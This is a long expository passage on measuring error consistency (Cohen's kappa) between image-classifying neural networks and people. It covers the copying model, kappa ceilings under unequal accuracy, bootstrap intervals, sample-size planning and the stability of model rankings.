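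The two always agree on copied images, and they agree at the chance rate on the others:

observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × chance agreement

Subtracting chance agreement from both sides leaves c × (1 − chance agreement), and dividing by (1 − chance agreement) leaves c. Kappa therefore equals the probability of copying. Proposition 1 of the paper proves this for any number of answer categories. If the accuracies differ, the relation needs a correction factor.

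In the 160-image example, a kappa of 0.10 corresponds to one observer copying the other's result on 16 images. At 75% accuracy, four of those results would be failures. On the other 144 images, both observers would fail by coincidence on one in 16, or nine images, which brings the total to the 13 shared failures in the example. For the two networks, kappa corresponds to copying on about 107 images, which gives about 27 shared failures, and coincidence adds about three more.

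The copying model describes how much two observers agree, but not why. No observer copies another in these experiments, and a negative kappa cannot be a probability of copying. The pooled observers from the earlier example had a kappa of 0.375, the same as if one had copied 37.5% of the other's results, yet their results were independent on every image. Copying and shared difficulty can produce identical tables of four counts, so we cannot tell from a single kappa which one caused the agreement.

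### From shared errors to a shared strategy

In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a "necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies.

The "not sufficient" part is correct, as the two sorting programs showed. The paper also cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated, either one affects the other or something else affects both. When two observers see the same picture, the picture itself is always a possible common cause. If they give different wrong answers, that could be evidence against a shared strategy, but kappa does not reflect the difference, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out.

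The "necessary" part is true of observers without any randomness. If two of them follow exactly the same procedure, they give the same answer to every image, so kappa is 1 as long as they make at least one mistake. Any lower value means that their procedures differ, although the difference may be trivial.

Two people with identical strategies can have zero error consistency if their answers vary. Suppose lapses of attention give each of them a 75% chance of being right on every image. Their failures are independent, so kappa is expected to be zero. Geirhos and colleagues' statement that zero error consistency implies different strategies is therefore too strong for people. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, accounted for this variation by showing people some noisy patterns twice and using how often their two answers agreed to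 estimate how well any model could predict their answers.

A trained network normally gives the same answer each time it sees an image, but its training involves chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. The networks differed only in the random numbers used during training. One photograph was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks, another by 60.7%, and both by 21.83%. This is almost exactly the 21.97% expected if success on one photograph were unrelated to success on the other.

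We can also estimate kappa between two of these networks from Jordan's figures. Average accuracy was 94.4%, so p(1 − p) is about 0.053. Chance differences between training runs account for about 0.021 of this, which leaves 0.032 for differences in difficulty between photographs. Dividing 0.032 by 0.053 gives a kappa of about 0.60. These networks had the same design, training images and training method, so a kappa well below 1 is normal even for observers this similar.

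Whether a kappa between networks of different designs counts as high depends on the kappa between networks of the same design. In the experiments of Meding and colleagues, networks of different designs had a kappa of 0.7 and networks of the same design had about the same, so on those photographs kappa gave no sign that design made a difference.

For people, the corresponding standard is the human-human baseline. Measured against it, much of the argument that low kappa indicates a different strategy still holds. Suppose that people share a strategy but their answers vary at random, while a network uses the same strategy without the randomness. If the network is as accurate as the people and is right on the images they find easiest, it should agree with them at least as well as they agree with each other, because only one observer in the pair varies at random.

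The easy and hard images from earlier show this when pooled into a single condition of mixed difficulty. A network that was right on all 100 easy images and 20 of the hard ones would have the same 60% accuracy as the people, but its expected kappa with a person would be 0.50, compared with 0.375 between two people. So if people agree with each other well above chance but not with a network of equal accuracy, random variation in the people's answers is a poor explanation for the network's low kappa. If people barely agree with each other either, a low kappa for the network is weak evidence of a different strategy.

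The comparison depends on equal accuracy because observers with the same strategy can differ in skill. Suppose two people look at the 160 images in the same way, but the second has sharper eyesight. The first fails on 40 images and the second on only 10, all of which the first also got wrong. Kappa is then only 0.33, even though they use the same strategy.

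## Reading the result when accuracies differ

The two people with unequal eyesight could not have had a kappa above 0.33, because one failed on 40 images and the other on only 10. More generally, Geirhos and colleagues write in an appendix to their 2020 paper that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it."

The correction works as intended when two observers fail independently, in which case kappa should be about zero. Geirhos and colleagues simulated pairs of independent observers across the whole range of accuracies and found no correlation between kappa and chance agreement, so high accuracy alone does not produce a high kappa. But if the observers' failures are related, their accuracies limit how high kappa can go.

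### The kappa ceiling

Two observers with different accuracies must disagree on some images. If one is right on 95% of the images and the other on 75%, then on at least 20% of them the first is right and the second wrong. The most they can agree is therefore:

largest observed agreement = 1 − |p1 − p2|

They reach this value when the more accurate observer fails only on images that the other also gets wrong. Putting it into the formula for kappa gives the kappa ceiling:

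kappa ceiling = (1 − |p1 − p2| − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person is right on 75 of 100 images and a network on 95, and all five of the network's failures are among the person's 25. Both are right on 75 images and both wrong on five, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725. Kappa is therefore 0.075/0.275, or 0.27, the highest value possible at these accuracies. The lowest is −0.09, which occurs if the network fails only on images that the person got right. Kappa can therefore range only from −0.09 to 0.27 here, instead of from −1 to 1. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports an average human-human kappa of 0.43 on the model-vs-human images, which this network could not reach even with the greatest possible overlap in errors.

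The gap in percentage points is a poor guide to the ceiling. A gap of 20 points gives a ceiling of 0.62 if the accuracies are 40% and 60%, 0.27 if they are 75% and 95%, and 0.07 if they are 79% and 99%. What matters is the ratio of the observers' odds of being right. The person's odds are 3 to 1 and the network's are 19 to 1, which is 6.3 times as high. If R is this ratio, with the larger odds on top, the formula simplifies to:

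kappa ceiling = 2 / (1 + R)

Some published limits on kappa are looser because they use less information. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* derives one from the accuracy difference d alone, (1 − d)²/(1 + d²). No pair can exceed this limit, and only pairs whose accuracies lie equally far above and below 50% can reach it. For the person and the network it gives 0.62, more than twice the true ceiling. The 2020 paper derives limits from chance agreement alone, and its upper limit is 1 whenever chance agreement is at least 0.5. Two observers who are both about 83.5% accurate have the same chance agreement as the person and the network, 0.725, but they could agree completely. A graph of kappa against chance agreement therefore cannot show how high a particular pair's kappa could have been, because that depends on both accuracies.

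### Accuracy near 100% or near chance

If the network is right on every image, it agrees with the person exactly when the person is right. Observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the person's accuracy, so the numerator of kappa is zero. Kappa is therefore 0 unless the person is also perfect, in which case it is undefined. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* proves this and notes that the same holds for an observer who is always wrong. A kappa of zero usually suggests that two observers fail independently, but here it means only that one of them had no failures or no successes to compare.

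Kappa is almost as uninformative when accuracy is just below 100%. If a person gets 75% of 160 images right and a network misses only one, kappa can only be 0.04, if the person also missed that image, or −0.01, if not. A network with 99% accuracy has about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 160 images, and its kappa with anyone who made a mistake would then be exactly 0. Such cases pull the average down, which is why simulated kappas in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* were too low when accuracy was extreme and there were few images.

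The ceiling on error consistency is also low when a network guesses and a person is usually right. With 16 categories, a guessing network is right on 6.25% of images, and its error consistency with a person who is right on 75% can be at most 0.04. The model-vs-human averages include such cases because the toolbox's cut-off applies only to people.

### Copying when accuracies differ

Proposition 2 of *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* extends the copying model to unequal accuracies. The network still copies the person's result with probability c, but on the remaining images it is right or wrong independently, at whatever rate brings its overall accuracy to p2. If p1 is the person's accuracy, then:

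kappa = c × f

f = (1 − p1² − (1 − p1)²) / (1 − p1p2 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2))

The denominator of f is one minus the chance agreement between the person and the network. The numerator is one minus the chance agreement between the person and a second observer who is as accurate as the person. If the person and the network are equally accurate, the numerator and denominator are equal and f is 1.

For the person at 75% and the network at 95%, f is 0.375/0.275, or 1.36. In this case c cannot be higher than 0.2, because copying brings in the person's mistakes. The person fails on a quarter of the images, so a network that copied 20% of the person's results would fail on 5% of all images through copying alone, which is its entire error rate. Multiplying 0.2 by 1.36 gives 0.27, the same ceiling as before.

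| Network's accuracy | Highest c, person at 75% | f, person at 75% | Kappa ceiling, person at 75% | Kappa ceiling, person at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 1.36 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1.47 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Two networks that copy a person equally often can therefore have different kappas. If the person's accuracy is 75%, a network that copies one result in five has a kappa of 0.15 when its own accuracy is 50% and 0.27 when it is 95%.

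The copying probability also depends on who copies whom. If the person copies the network, f is 0.35 and c can be as high as 0.79. Their product is again 0.27. The same table of right and wrong answers could therefore come from a network that copies a fifth of the person's results or from a person who copies almost four fifths of the network's. Unlike kappa, c requires choosing one observer as the reference.

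If the reference observer is right on exactly half the images, f is 1 and kappa equals c. Such an observer agrees by chance with half of the network's right answers and half of its wrong ones, so chance agreement is 0.5 whatever the network's accuracy. The numerator and denominator of f are then both 0.5.

### Why pairs of people start ahead

People tend to be closer in accuracy to each other than to a network, so the human-human baseline has a higher maximum kappa. Two people with accuracies of 75% and 80% can reach a kappa of at most 0.86, while a person at 75% and a network at 95% can reach at most 0.27. If each pair reached half its maximum, kappa would be 0.43 for the two people and 0.14 for the person and the network.

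*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* shows this imbalance in the 2021 data by plotting the two observers' accuracies for every pair in every condition. Pairs of people lie fairly close to the line of equal accuracy, while pairs of a network and a person spread much further from it, in many conditions so far that the maximum possible kappa is very low. This difference alone should make kappa higher for pairs of people. Some pairs of people are also poorly matched, however. For example, two of the ten people who judged the edge drawings were right on 61% and 96% of them, which limits their kappa to 0.12.

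The same paper recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals and confirmed that people agree with each other more than networks agree with people. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which resamples the collected trials many times, and they show that the difference is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But each new sample has roughly the same unequal accuracies as the original, so the intervals do not show how much of the difference would remain if accuracies were equal.

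In the edge-drawing data, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that kappa was low wherever the accuracy difference was large, and concluded that accuracy explains at least part of the low agreement between people and networks. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Nearly all the networks were much less accurate on those drawings than nearly all the people, so most pairs with a large accuracy difference consisted of a person and a network. The plot therefore can't separate the effect of different accuracy from the effect of different strategies.

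A better check is how close each kappa comes to its ceiling. A kappa of 0.25 under a ceiling of 0.27 means the two observers share almost as many failures as they could. If kappa is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.5, unequal accuracy does little to explain the low kappa, because the ceiling allowed much more agreement.

Recent studies still often interpret kappa without this check. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports that 34 of its 45 models recognised silhouettes more accurately than people, and that 30 of those 34 had a lower kappa with people than people had with each other, at a median of 78% of the human-human value. The paper denies that this is an artefact of measurement, because kappa is a chance-corrected covariance, which accuracy "leaves free". That is true only within limits, because the two accuracies restrict how much two lists of right and wrong answers can vary together. The paper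 also reports a weak rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and kappa. The ceiling on kappa could contribute to this weak correlation, because it rises until the model is as accurate as the person and then falls.

Two other findings are harder to explain by the ceiling. Four models were more accurate than people and still matched or exceeded the human-human kappa, and several others were as accurate as those four but had a lower kappa. Models with the same accuracy have the same ceiling, so apart from sampling error, the differences in their kappa must come from which silhouettes they failed on.

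### What researchers can do about unequal accuracy

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* recommends using images that people get right half the time, because a network might otherwise appear less human just for being more accurate. Such images make kappa equal to the copying probability for networks of any accuracy. But when people are right on more than half the images, f is above 1 for a more accurate network, which raises its kappa. The limit on copying lowers its kappa, and that limit remains when people are at 50%. A network at 95% then cannot have a kappa above 0.10, which is a lower ceiling than with people at 75% because the accuracies are further apart.

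People differ in accuracy, so the same images cannot put everyone at exactly 50%. The choice of images also matters, because a mixture of very easy and almost impossible ones would give nearly any two observers a high kappa just because they find the same images easy or hard. The paper's practical advice is to aim for an accuracy of about 75% and never more than 90%, partly to keep participants motivated. This conflicts with its recommendation of 50%, which suits an experiment that will compare networks of very different accuracy with the same people. A target of 75% is reasonable if the networks are also likely to be near 75%.

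The ceiling on kappa is 1 when the two accuracies are equal, so matching them removes the limit. One way is to compare people only with networks that are about as accurate, but this leaves out the best and worst networks. Another is to make the task harder for one side. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* did this with a large vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Blurring its input images lowered its average accuracy on the benchmark from 78% to 72%, the human average, and raised its kappa with people from 0.28 to 0.37. Stronger blur eventually lowered kappa again.

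Better-matched accuracy probably explains only some of that rise. Average accuracies of 78% and 72% put kappa's ceiling at 0.84. If kappa had stayed at the same fraction of its ceiling, it would have risen to about 0.33. This estimate is rough, because accuracies can differ more within single conditions than they do on average, but it suggests that blur also changed which images the network failed on. The main objection to matching accuracy by manipulating the network's images is that the network no longer receives the same images as the people, so the result describes the network together with the filter.

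Adding mistakes at random would not work either. If the network at 95% shares all five of its failures with the person, and we randomly make enough of its right answers wrong to bring it down to 75%, the ceiling on kappa rises to 1. But kappa itself falls from 0.27 to about 0.16, because the new failures don't depend on the images. The loss of accuracy has to depend on how difficult the images are.

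A third option is to drop the conditions in which accuracies are far apart. Kappa is almost necessarily low in these conditions, so they do little except lower the average. But *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* objects that the choice of conditions would then depend on the network. A network that fails badly on strong noise would lose those conditions while a more robust one would keep them, so their averages would come from different tests. The toolbox's existing rule avoids this because it uses only human accuracy, so every network has the same conditions. Researchers could agree on a subset in which all the networks' accuracies are reasonably close to people's, but they would have to revise it whenever a new network's accuracy was too far away.

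It is also possible to keep all the data and stretch the scale. Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, proposes a score for any two raters that is 1 at the largest agreement their answers allow, 0 at chance agreement and −1 at the smallest possible agreement. Above chance, the score is:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (largest observed agreement − chance agreement)

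Dividing kappa by the highest value the two accuracies allow gives the copying probability as a share of its own maximum. A person with 75% accuracy and a network with 95% accuracy would have a score of 1 if the network failed only on images where the person also failed.

In a 1960 passage that Safak quotes, Jacob Cohen anticipated the main objection, which is that disagreement forced on two raters by unequal totals is still disagreement, with the same consequences as any other. Safak's own example shows how much the score can differ from ordinary agreement. One rater puts 10% of cases in category A and the other puts 90% there. They agree on only 20% of cases, but this is the most their totals allow, so their score is 1. Two other raters, who each use both categories equally often, agree on 40% of cases and have a score of −0.2.

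Cohen's objection matters if a person and a network are to work together. The 20 images that only the network recognises are then a real difference between them, and a score that ignores those images is misleading. The objection is weaker if the question is whether the two find the same images hard, because one may simply be better at the same task.

Rescaling also magnifies the effect of chance. The network with one failure in 160 images had a kappa of 0.04 or −0.01, and its rescaled score would be 1 or −1. With five failures in 100 images, moving one failure to a different image can change the score by 0.27 but kappa by only 0.07. Safak restricts direct comparisons of the score to tables with the same chance agreement and the same range of possible agreement, which rules out most comparisons between networks of different accuracy.

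Another way to rescale error consistency is to divide it by the human-human baseline. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, does this in each condition. The result shows how a network compares with a typical pair of people, but it does not correct for the difference in ceilings.

The last remedy is to leave kappa as it is and report the ceiling beside it. The ceiling can be calculated from the two accuracies alone, and it shows whether a higher kappa was possible. Without it, readers tend to assume that the ceiling is 1. *LAION-C*, for example, compares its kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 with a theoretical maximum of 1. If people were right on 50% of a set of images and a network on 70%, the ceiling would be 0.60, and a kappa of 0.45 would be three quarters of that.

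The calculation is harder for an average over many people and conditions, because one list of answers has to be compared with several people at once. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* does it for the whole model-vs-human benchmark. If a network gets a fixed number of images right in a condition, its average kappa is highest when those are the images that most people got right, with each person's answers weighted according to their accuracy. The researchers tried every possible number of correct answers in every condition and combined the results. The highest possible average kappa is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%.

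The maximum is below 1 because the people disagree with each other, so no network can match them all. It can still be higher than the human-human average of 0.43. Suppose one person is right on the first and second of four images, and another on the first and third. Their kappa is 0, but a network that is right only on the first image has a kappa of 0.5 with each of them. The paper's own illustration, with one person who is always right and one who is always wrong, fails because kappa with either of them is zero whatever the network does. In practice, a network probably can't reach 0.674, because the calculation chooses the best answers using the human data, which include lapses of attention that no network could predict from the images.

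## Deciding how many images are needed and how far to trust a ranking

A kappa from 160 images is an estimate, and another 160 images with the same distortion would give a different value, even for the same two observers. Many comparisons nevertheless report kappa as a single number. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* points out that *LAION-C* and the experiment with rotated objects gave no confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value.

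### An interval from the existing answers

The bootstrap produces an interval without collecting new data. For two observers and 160 images, it works as follows:

1. List the images in rows, with both observers' results (right or wrong) in each row.
2. Draw 160 rows at random, putting each row back before drawing the next. Some images come up several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate kappa from the drawn rows.
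4. Repeat the drawing and the calculation thousands of times.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the kappas. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

The two observers' results for an image must be drawn together, because drawing them separately would remove the pairing and the kappas would centre on zero.

A few thousand repetitions may be too few. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of language models, used 10,000 for some of its results because the intervals from 2,000 varied noticeably with the random numbers drawn. The extra repetitions take little computing time.

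A formula can also give an approximate interval for kappa, but the one Cohen published with kappa in 1960 was wrong. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected it, after finding that the existing formulas seemed to overestimate the standard error, which made intervals too wide and tests too cautious. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues noted that influential publications still used the original interval.

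In the earlier 160-image example, network A had a kappa of 0.10 with the person and 0.67 with network B. The corrected formula gives an interval of −0.06 to 0.26 for the first kappa and 0.53 to 0.80 for the second, and a bootstrap should give nearly the same intervals. So 160 images are enough to show that network A shares more failures with network B than with the person, but not that it shares more with the person than chance would produce.

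### A test against independent observers

To test whether a kappa could have arisen by chance, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* simulates pairs of observers whose failures are unrelated. Because the observers' true accuracies are uncertain, the simulation first draws a plausible accuracy for each from a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on the numbers of right and wrong answers. It then uses those accuracies to generate right or wrong results for each observer independently, image by image, and calculates kappa. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated kappas that are further from zero than the observed kappa.

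The paper's formula for the beta distribution uses the counts of successes and failures unchanged. But the paper assumes that all accuracies are equally likely beforehand, which requires adding one to each count. The omission hardly matters unless an observer has almost no failures or almost no successes.

For network A and the person, about a fifth of the simulated pairs would have a kappa further from zero than 0.10. With 1,280 images, fewer than one in a thousand would, so the same kappa would be very strong evidence against independence. When the researchers tested the CLIP network against people in the model-vs-human conditions, most kappas were significant, and the exceptions were close to zero.

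In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used a similar simulation to draw chance bands on their graphs. They simulated 88.2 million pairs and marked the middle 95% of the kappas at each level of chance agreement. They concentrated the simulations on very high and very low accuracies, where kappa is least stable. At an accuracy of 75%, the band runs from about −0.15 to 0.15 for 160 images and from about −0.05 to 0.05 for 1,280.

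A chance band is centred on zero and a bootstrap interval on the measured kappa, so they can't be used interchangeably. If two networks both lie outside the chance band, neither fails independently of people, but we can't tell from the band which network's errors are more like people's.

### Planning an experiment with a copying observer

Before an experiment there are no answers to resample, but the copying model can generate simulated ones. It can produce two lists of results with any accuracies and any kappa those accuracies allow.

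Suppose researchers expect a person to be right on 75% of the images and a network on 60%, with a kappa of 0.30. The factor f for these accuracies is 0.83, so the simulated network must copy the person's result with probability 0.30/0.83 = 0.36. On the images it does not copy, it must be right 52% of the time to reach 60% overall. The researchers simulate the person's results, then the network's, and calculate kappa. Repeating this with 160, 400 or 1,000 images shows how much kappa would vary in an experiment of each size.

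The published procedure makes the intervals too narrow because it copies a fixed number of results, while in a real sample that number would vary by chance. With both accuracies at 75% and a kappa of 0.5, they are about 13% too narrow. Deciding separately for each image whether to copy the result avoids the problem.

Using the corrected formula is quicker. *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's K* recommends using enough images to keep the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) below a limit set in advance. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many images. The table gives the approximate width of the 95% interval when kappa is 0.5 and the two observers are equally accurate.

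| Images | Both 50% accurate | Both 75% | Both 90% | Both 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The simulations in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* also gave a width of about 0.2 at 400 images. That is roughly the difference between human-human and network-human kappa in the 2021 comparison, so with 400 images a single pair of observers is a poor basis for measuring this difference.

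The values for 160 images and 95% accuracy are too optimistic, because each observer fails on only about eight images. Kappa also tends to come out too low when observers get almost every image right or almost every image wrong, as explained earlier.

The paper therefore advises at least 1,000 trials per observer. It gives conflicting recommendations for human accuracy, 50% and 75%, but the choice makes little difference to precision. With 1,000 images, the interval is only 0.01 narrower at 50%.

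Researchers can divide the 1,000 images among several conditions without losing much precision in the average kappa. Five conditions of 160 images each give five imprecise kappas, but their errors partly cancel, and the average is about as precise as a kappa from 800 images in a single condition. The kappa for each condition is still imprecise, so a claim about one level of blur needs enough images at that level.

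Even 1,000 images may not be enough to tell two similar networks apart. With one person as the reference and accuracies near 75%, each network's kappa is uncertain by about ±0.06. If the uncertainties in the two kappas were independent, the difference between the kappas would be uncertain by about ±0.09. Averaging over several people and image sets reduces this uncertainty, and so does comparing the networks on the same images.

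### How stable is the ranking of 52 networks?

The 2021 comparison ranked 52 networks by their average kappa with people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* resampled the trials 10,000 times and recalculated everything each time, from the kappas within each condition to the final average over 17 image sets. Every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the order of the networks is less certain than the gap between people and networks.

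Each resample also produced a new ranking, which the researchers compared with the original using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of network pairs that kept their order minus the share that changed it. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means as many pairs changed order as kept it. The average tau was 0.88, which the researchers interpreted as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order. By their own definition of tau, the chance is 94%, because 94% minus 6% is 88%.

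The 52 networks form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 pairs therefore changed order in a typical resample. Most of these were probably pairs with similar scores, so the ranking can separate good networks from bad ones but can't reliably order networks that score about the same. A new experiment would probably change the order of more pairs, because both the old and new rankings would contain sampling error.

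Two networks' kappas can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so overlap alone does not establish the paper's conclusion that the differences between networks "are not resolved". Suppose two kappas are 0.08 apart and each has a margin of error of 0.05. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is only about 0.07, so the difference is statistically significant.

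The sampling errors in the two kappas are usually not independent, which makes interval overlap an even stricter test. If a sample happens to contain many images on which both networks agree with people, both kappas rise and the difference between them changes little. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) had the same problem when it tested language models on 40 shared scenarios. It used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws the same scenarios for two models and calculates the difference between their scores. For error consistency, each draw would use the same images for both networks, and one kappa would be subtracted from the other. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the data support ranking one network above the other.

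In another respect, the intervals are probably too narrow. The procedure resamples trials but keeps the same people, so it estimates how much kappa would change with new images but not with new participants. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), which compares generative models with people's judgements, resamples participants and scenes independently in each of 10,000 draws.

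Resampling observers works badly for an image set with only four of them. About nine times in ten, a sample of four drawn with replacement includes someone twice. A person's kappa with themself is 1, so those pairs have to be left out of the human-human baseline, and the remaining pairs come from only two or three people. Only more participants would solve this. The average over 17 sets is less vulnerable, because one unusual person has little influence on it.

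Results for a single image set are less certain than the overall average. The researchers show this for phase noise, where the networks' intervals are wide. Rankings from different sets were all positively correlated, but some correlations were much weaker than others. A network that ranks high on sketches may therefore rank lower on blurred photographs, even with unlimited data.

### Rankings without the original answers

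Brain-Score also ranks networks by their kappa with people, using the human answers from the 2021 comparison. It divides each kappa by the human-human kappa, which magnifies errors when the human-human kappa is low. An error of 0.04 in a network's kappa changes its score by 0.1 if the human-human kappa is 0.40, and by 0.4 if the human-human kappa is 0.10. The human-human kappa is also an estimate, often from only four people.

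*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* reanalysed these scores without the networks' individual answers, because Brain-Score does not store them and some of the networks are not public. The researchers reversed the division to recover the original kappas, then used the copying model to simulate answers with the same kappas. The simulation also required the accuracies of the people and the networks. The researchers had the people's accuracies from the 2021 data, but they could only calculate limits for the networks' accuracies. For example, if a person is right on 75% of the images and the kappa is 0.40, the network's accuracy must lie between 43% and 92%. The researchers used the middle of the range.

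The simulation also used a separate list of network answers for each person. This simplification probably makes the intervals too narrow, although the paper describes them as conservative. A real network has one list of answers, which is compared with everyone's, so an unusual sample of images shifts all its kappas in the same direction, and averaging over people removes less of the error than it does in the simulation.

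The intervals were still wide. A version of CLIP clearly ranked first, but any other network in the top ten could have been second. Assuming the lowest possible accuracy for each network produced the narrowest intervals, and the paper presents these as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

More trials would make these kappas more precise, but a network's place in the overall ranking also depends on how the benchmark combines its measures. In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined the overall Brain-Score, the average of a behavioural score and a neural score (how well the network predicts activity in the brain). Behavioural scores varied more between networks, so they largely determined the overall ranking. The two networks ranked highest overall were only 71st and 75th on the neural score. When the researchers averaged each network's ranks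 on the separate measures instead of its scores, the new ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the old one.

### Checking a claim that one network is more human-like

A reader can test most published claims of this kind with a few checks:

- Look for an interval around the difference between the two networks, calculated on the same images. With 400 images, one person and no such interval, a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance.
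- Compare each kappa with its ceiling. If one network is much closer to people in accuracy, that alone may explain its higher kappa.
- Count the people as well as the images, and see whether the interval allows for different participants.
- If the score is a ratio, find the human-human kappa in the denominator. A high ratio means little when people barely agree with each other.
- See whether the order is the same on other image sets, or at least whether the claim is limited to the set that was tested.
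- Ask how many networks the researchers compared. The highest of 52 scores is likely to owe something to luck, and a new set of images would be a fairer test of the winner.

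## Comparing standard image networks with each other and with people

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues made the first full comparison of error consistency between image networks and individual people. They reused the human answers from the group's earlier experiments on texture bias, in which ten people each judged 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge drawings and 160 silhouettes. They tested 16 convolutional networks on the same images. These were all the image classifiers in a widely used software library at the time, from AlexNet to the much deeper ResNet-152, and all were trained on ImageNet. Ordinary photographs served as a baseline, although only two people had judged them.

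An answer to a cue-conflict image counted as correct only if it named the shape, so naming the texture counted as an error even though the texture was in the image.

| Images | Kappa between people | Kappa between networks | People's average accuracy | Networks' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.33 | 0.62 | 78% | 18% |
| Edge drawings | 0.32 | 0.48 | 87% | 23% |
| Silhouettes | 0.48 | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
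| Ordinary photographs | 0.37 | 0.45 | about 96% | about 96% |

The paper's text gives the networks' average accuracy on silhouettes as 54%, but that is ResNet-50's accuracy. The average of the 16 accuracies the paper lists is 45%.

In all three experiments with unusual images, networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. Kappa between networks and people was close to zero on the cue-conflict images and the edge drawings, and higher on the silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks used strategies fairly similar to each other's and very probably different from people's.

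The paper's margins of error for the averages, 0.01 to 0.04, are probably too small because they were calculated as if all 120 pairs of networks were independent, although each network belongs to 15 of them. On the cue-conflict images, the gap between 0.62 and 0.33 is too wide for this to matter. On ordinary photographs, the human figure comes from a single pair of people, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

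### Agreement between networks of different designs

Kappa was high between networks from different families, and higher on average between networks from the same family, such as two ResNets. In the comparison of designs on edge drawings, the highest kappa was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them in different ways. ResNet-18 recognised only 32 of the 160 drawings. A kappa this high means that DenseNet-121 must have recognised about 29 of those 32, whereas it would have recognised about eight if the two networks' errors had been independent.

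At such low accuracies, some of the agreement may come from guessing habits. Guessing at random would give about ten right answers on the edge drawings, and three of the networks got only about 22 right. If networks fell back on the same category, for example by always answering "bottle", their kappa would rise. This is less of a concern for the silhouettes, where the networks were right almost half the time and their average kappa was even higher.

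Networks also agree closely on ordinary test photographs. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet networks on the 50,000 photographs of the validation set. Observed agreement averaged 85%, while independent networks with the same accuracies would have agreed on 62%. These averages give a kappa of about 0.6. All 66 networks were right on 27.8% of the photographs and all were wrong on 4.7%. Independent networks with the same average accuracy, 75.6%, would almost never have been unanimous.

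A kappa of 0.6 is higher than the 0.45 that Geirhos and colleagues found on ordinary photographs, but the tasks were different. The 66 networks had to choose among 1,000 classes, and almost any network can misclassify similar dog breeds or a photograph of several objects. With only 16 categories, most of those confusions no longer count as errors.

Mania and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one test, they compared 20 networks from an automated search for good designs. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of the photographs. Chance agreement at that accuracy is already about 94%, so kappa is again about 0.6, even though raw agreement was much higher than the 85% on ImageNet.

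The 2019 study was meant to explain why developers could reuse the same test photographs for years without misleading themselves. Any set of test photographs makes a network look slightly better or worse than it is. If networks failed independently, each would be overrated or underrated independently, and with enough networks one of them would probably look much better than it was. Networks that fail on the same photographs are mostly overrated or underrated together. By the standard calculation, developers could test about 257,000 networks on the ImageNet photographs and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for the observed similarity increased the number of networks about fourfold.

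Mania and colleagues also tried a simplified model in which some photographs are easy for every network and the networks fail independently on the rest. For this model to produce 85% agreement at the observed average accuracy, about 65% of the photographs would have to be easy, and almost none would be misclassified by all 66 networks. In fact, 27.8% were classified correctly by all 66 and 4.7% were misclassified by all 66. The first figure is low partly because the 66 included weak networks such as AlexNet, but the second means that some photographs were hard for every network. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the networks do not fail independently on the harder photographs.

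### Networks trained without category labels

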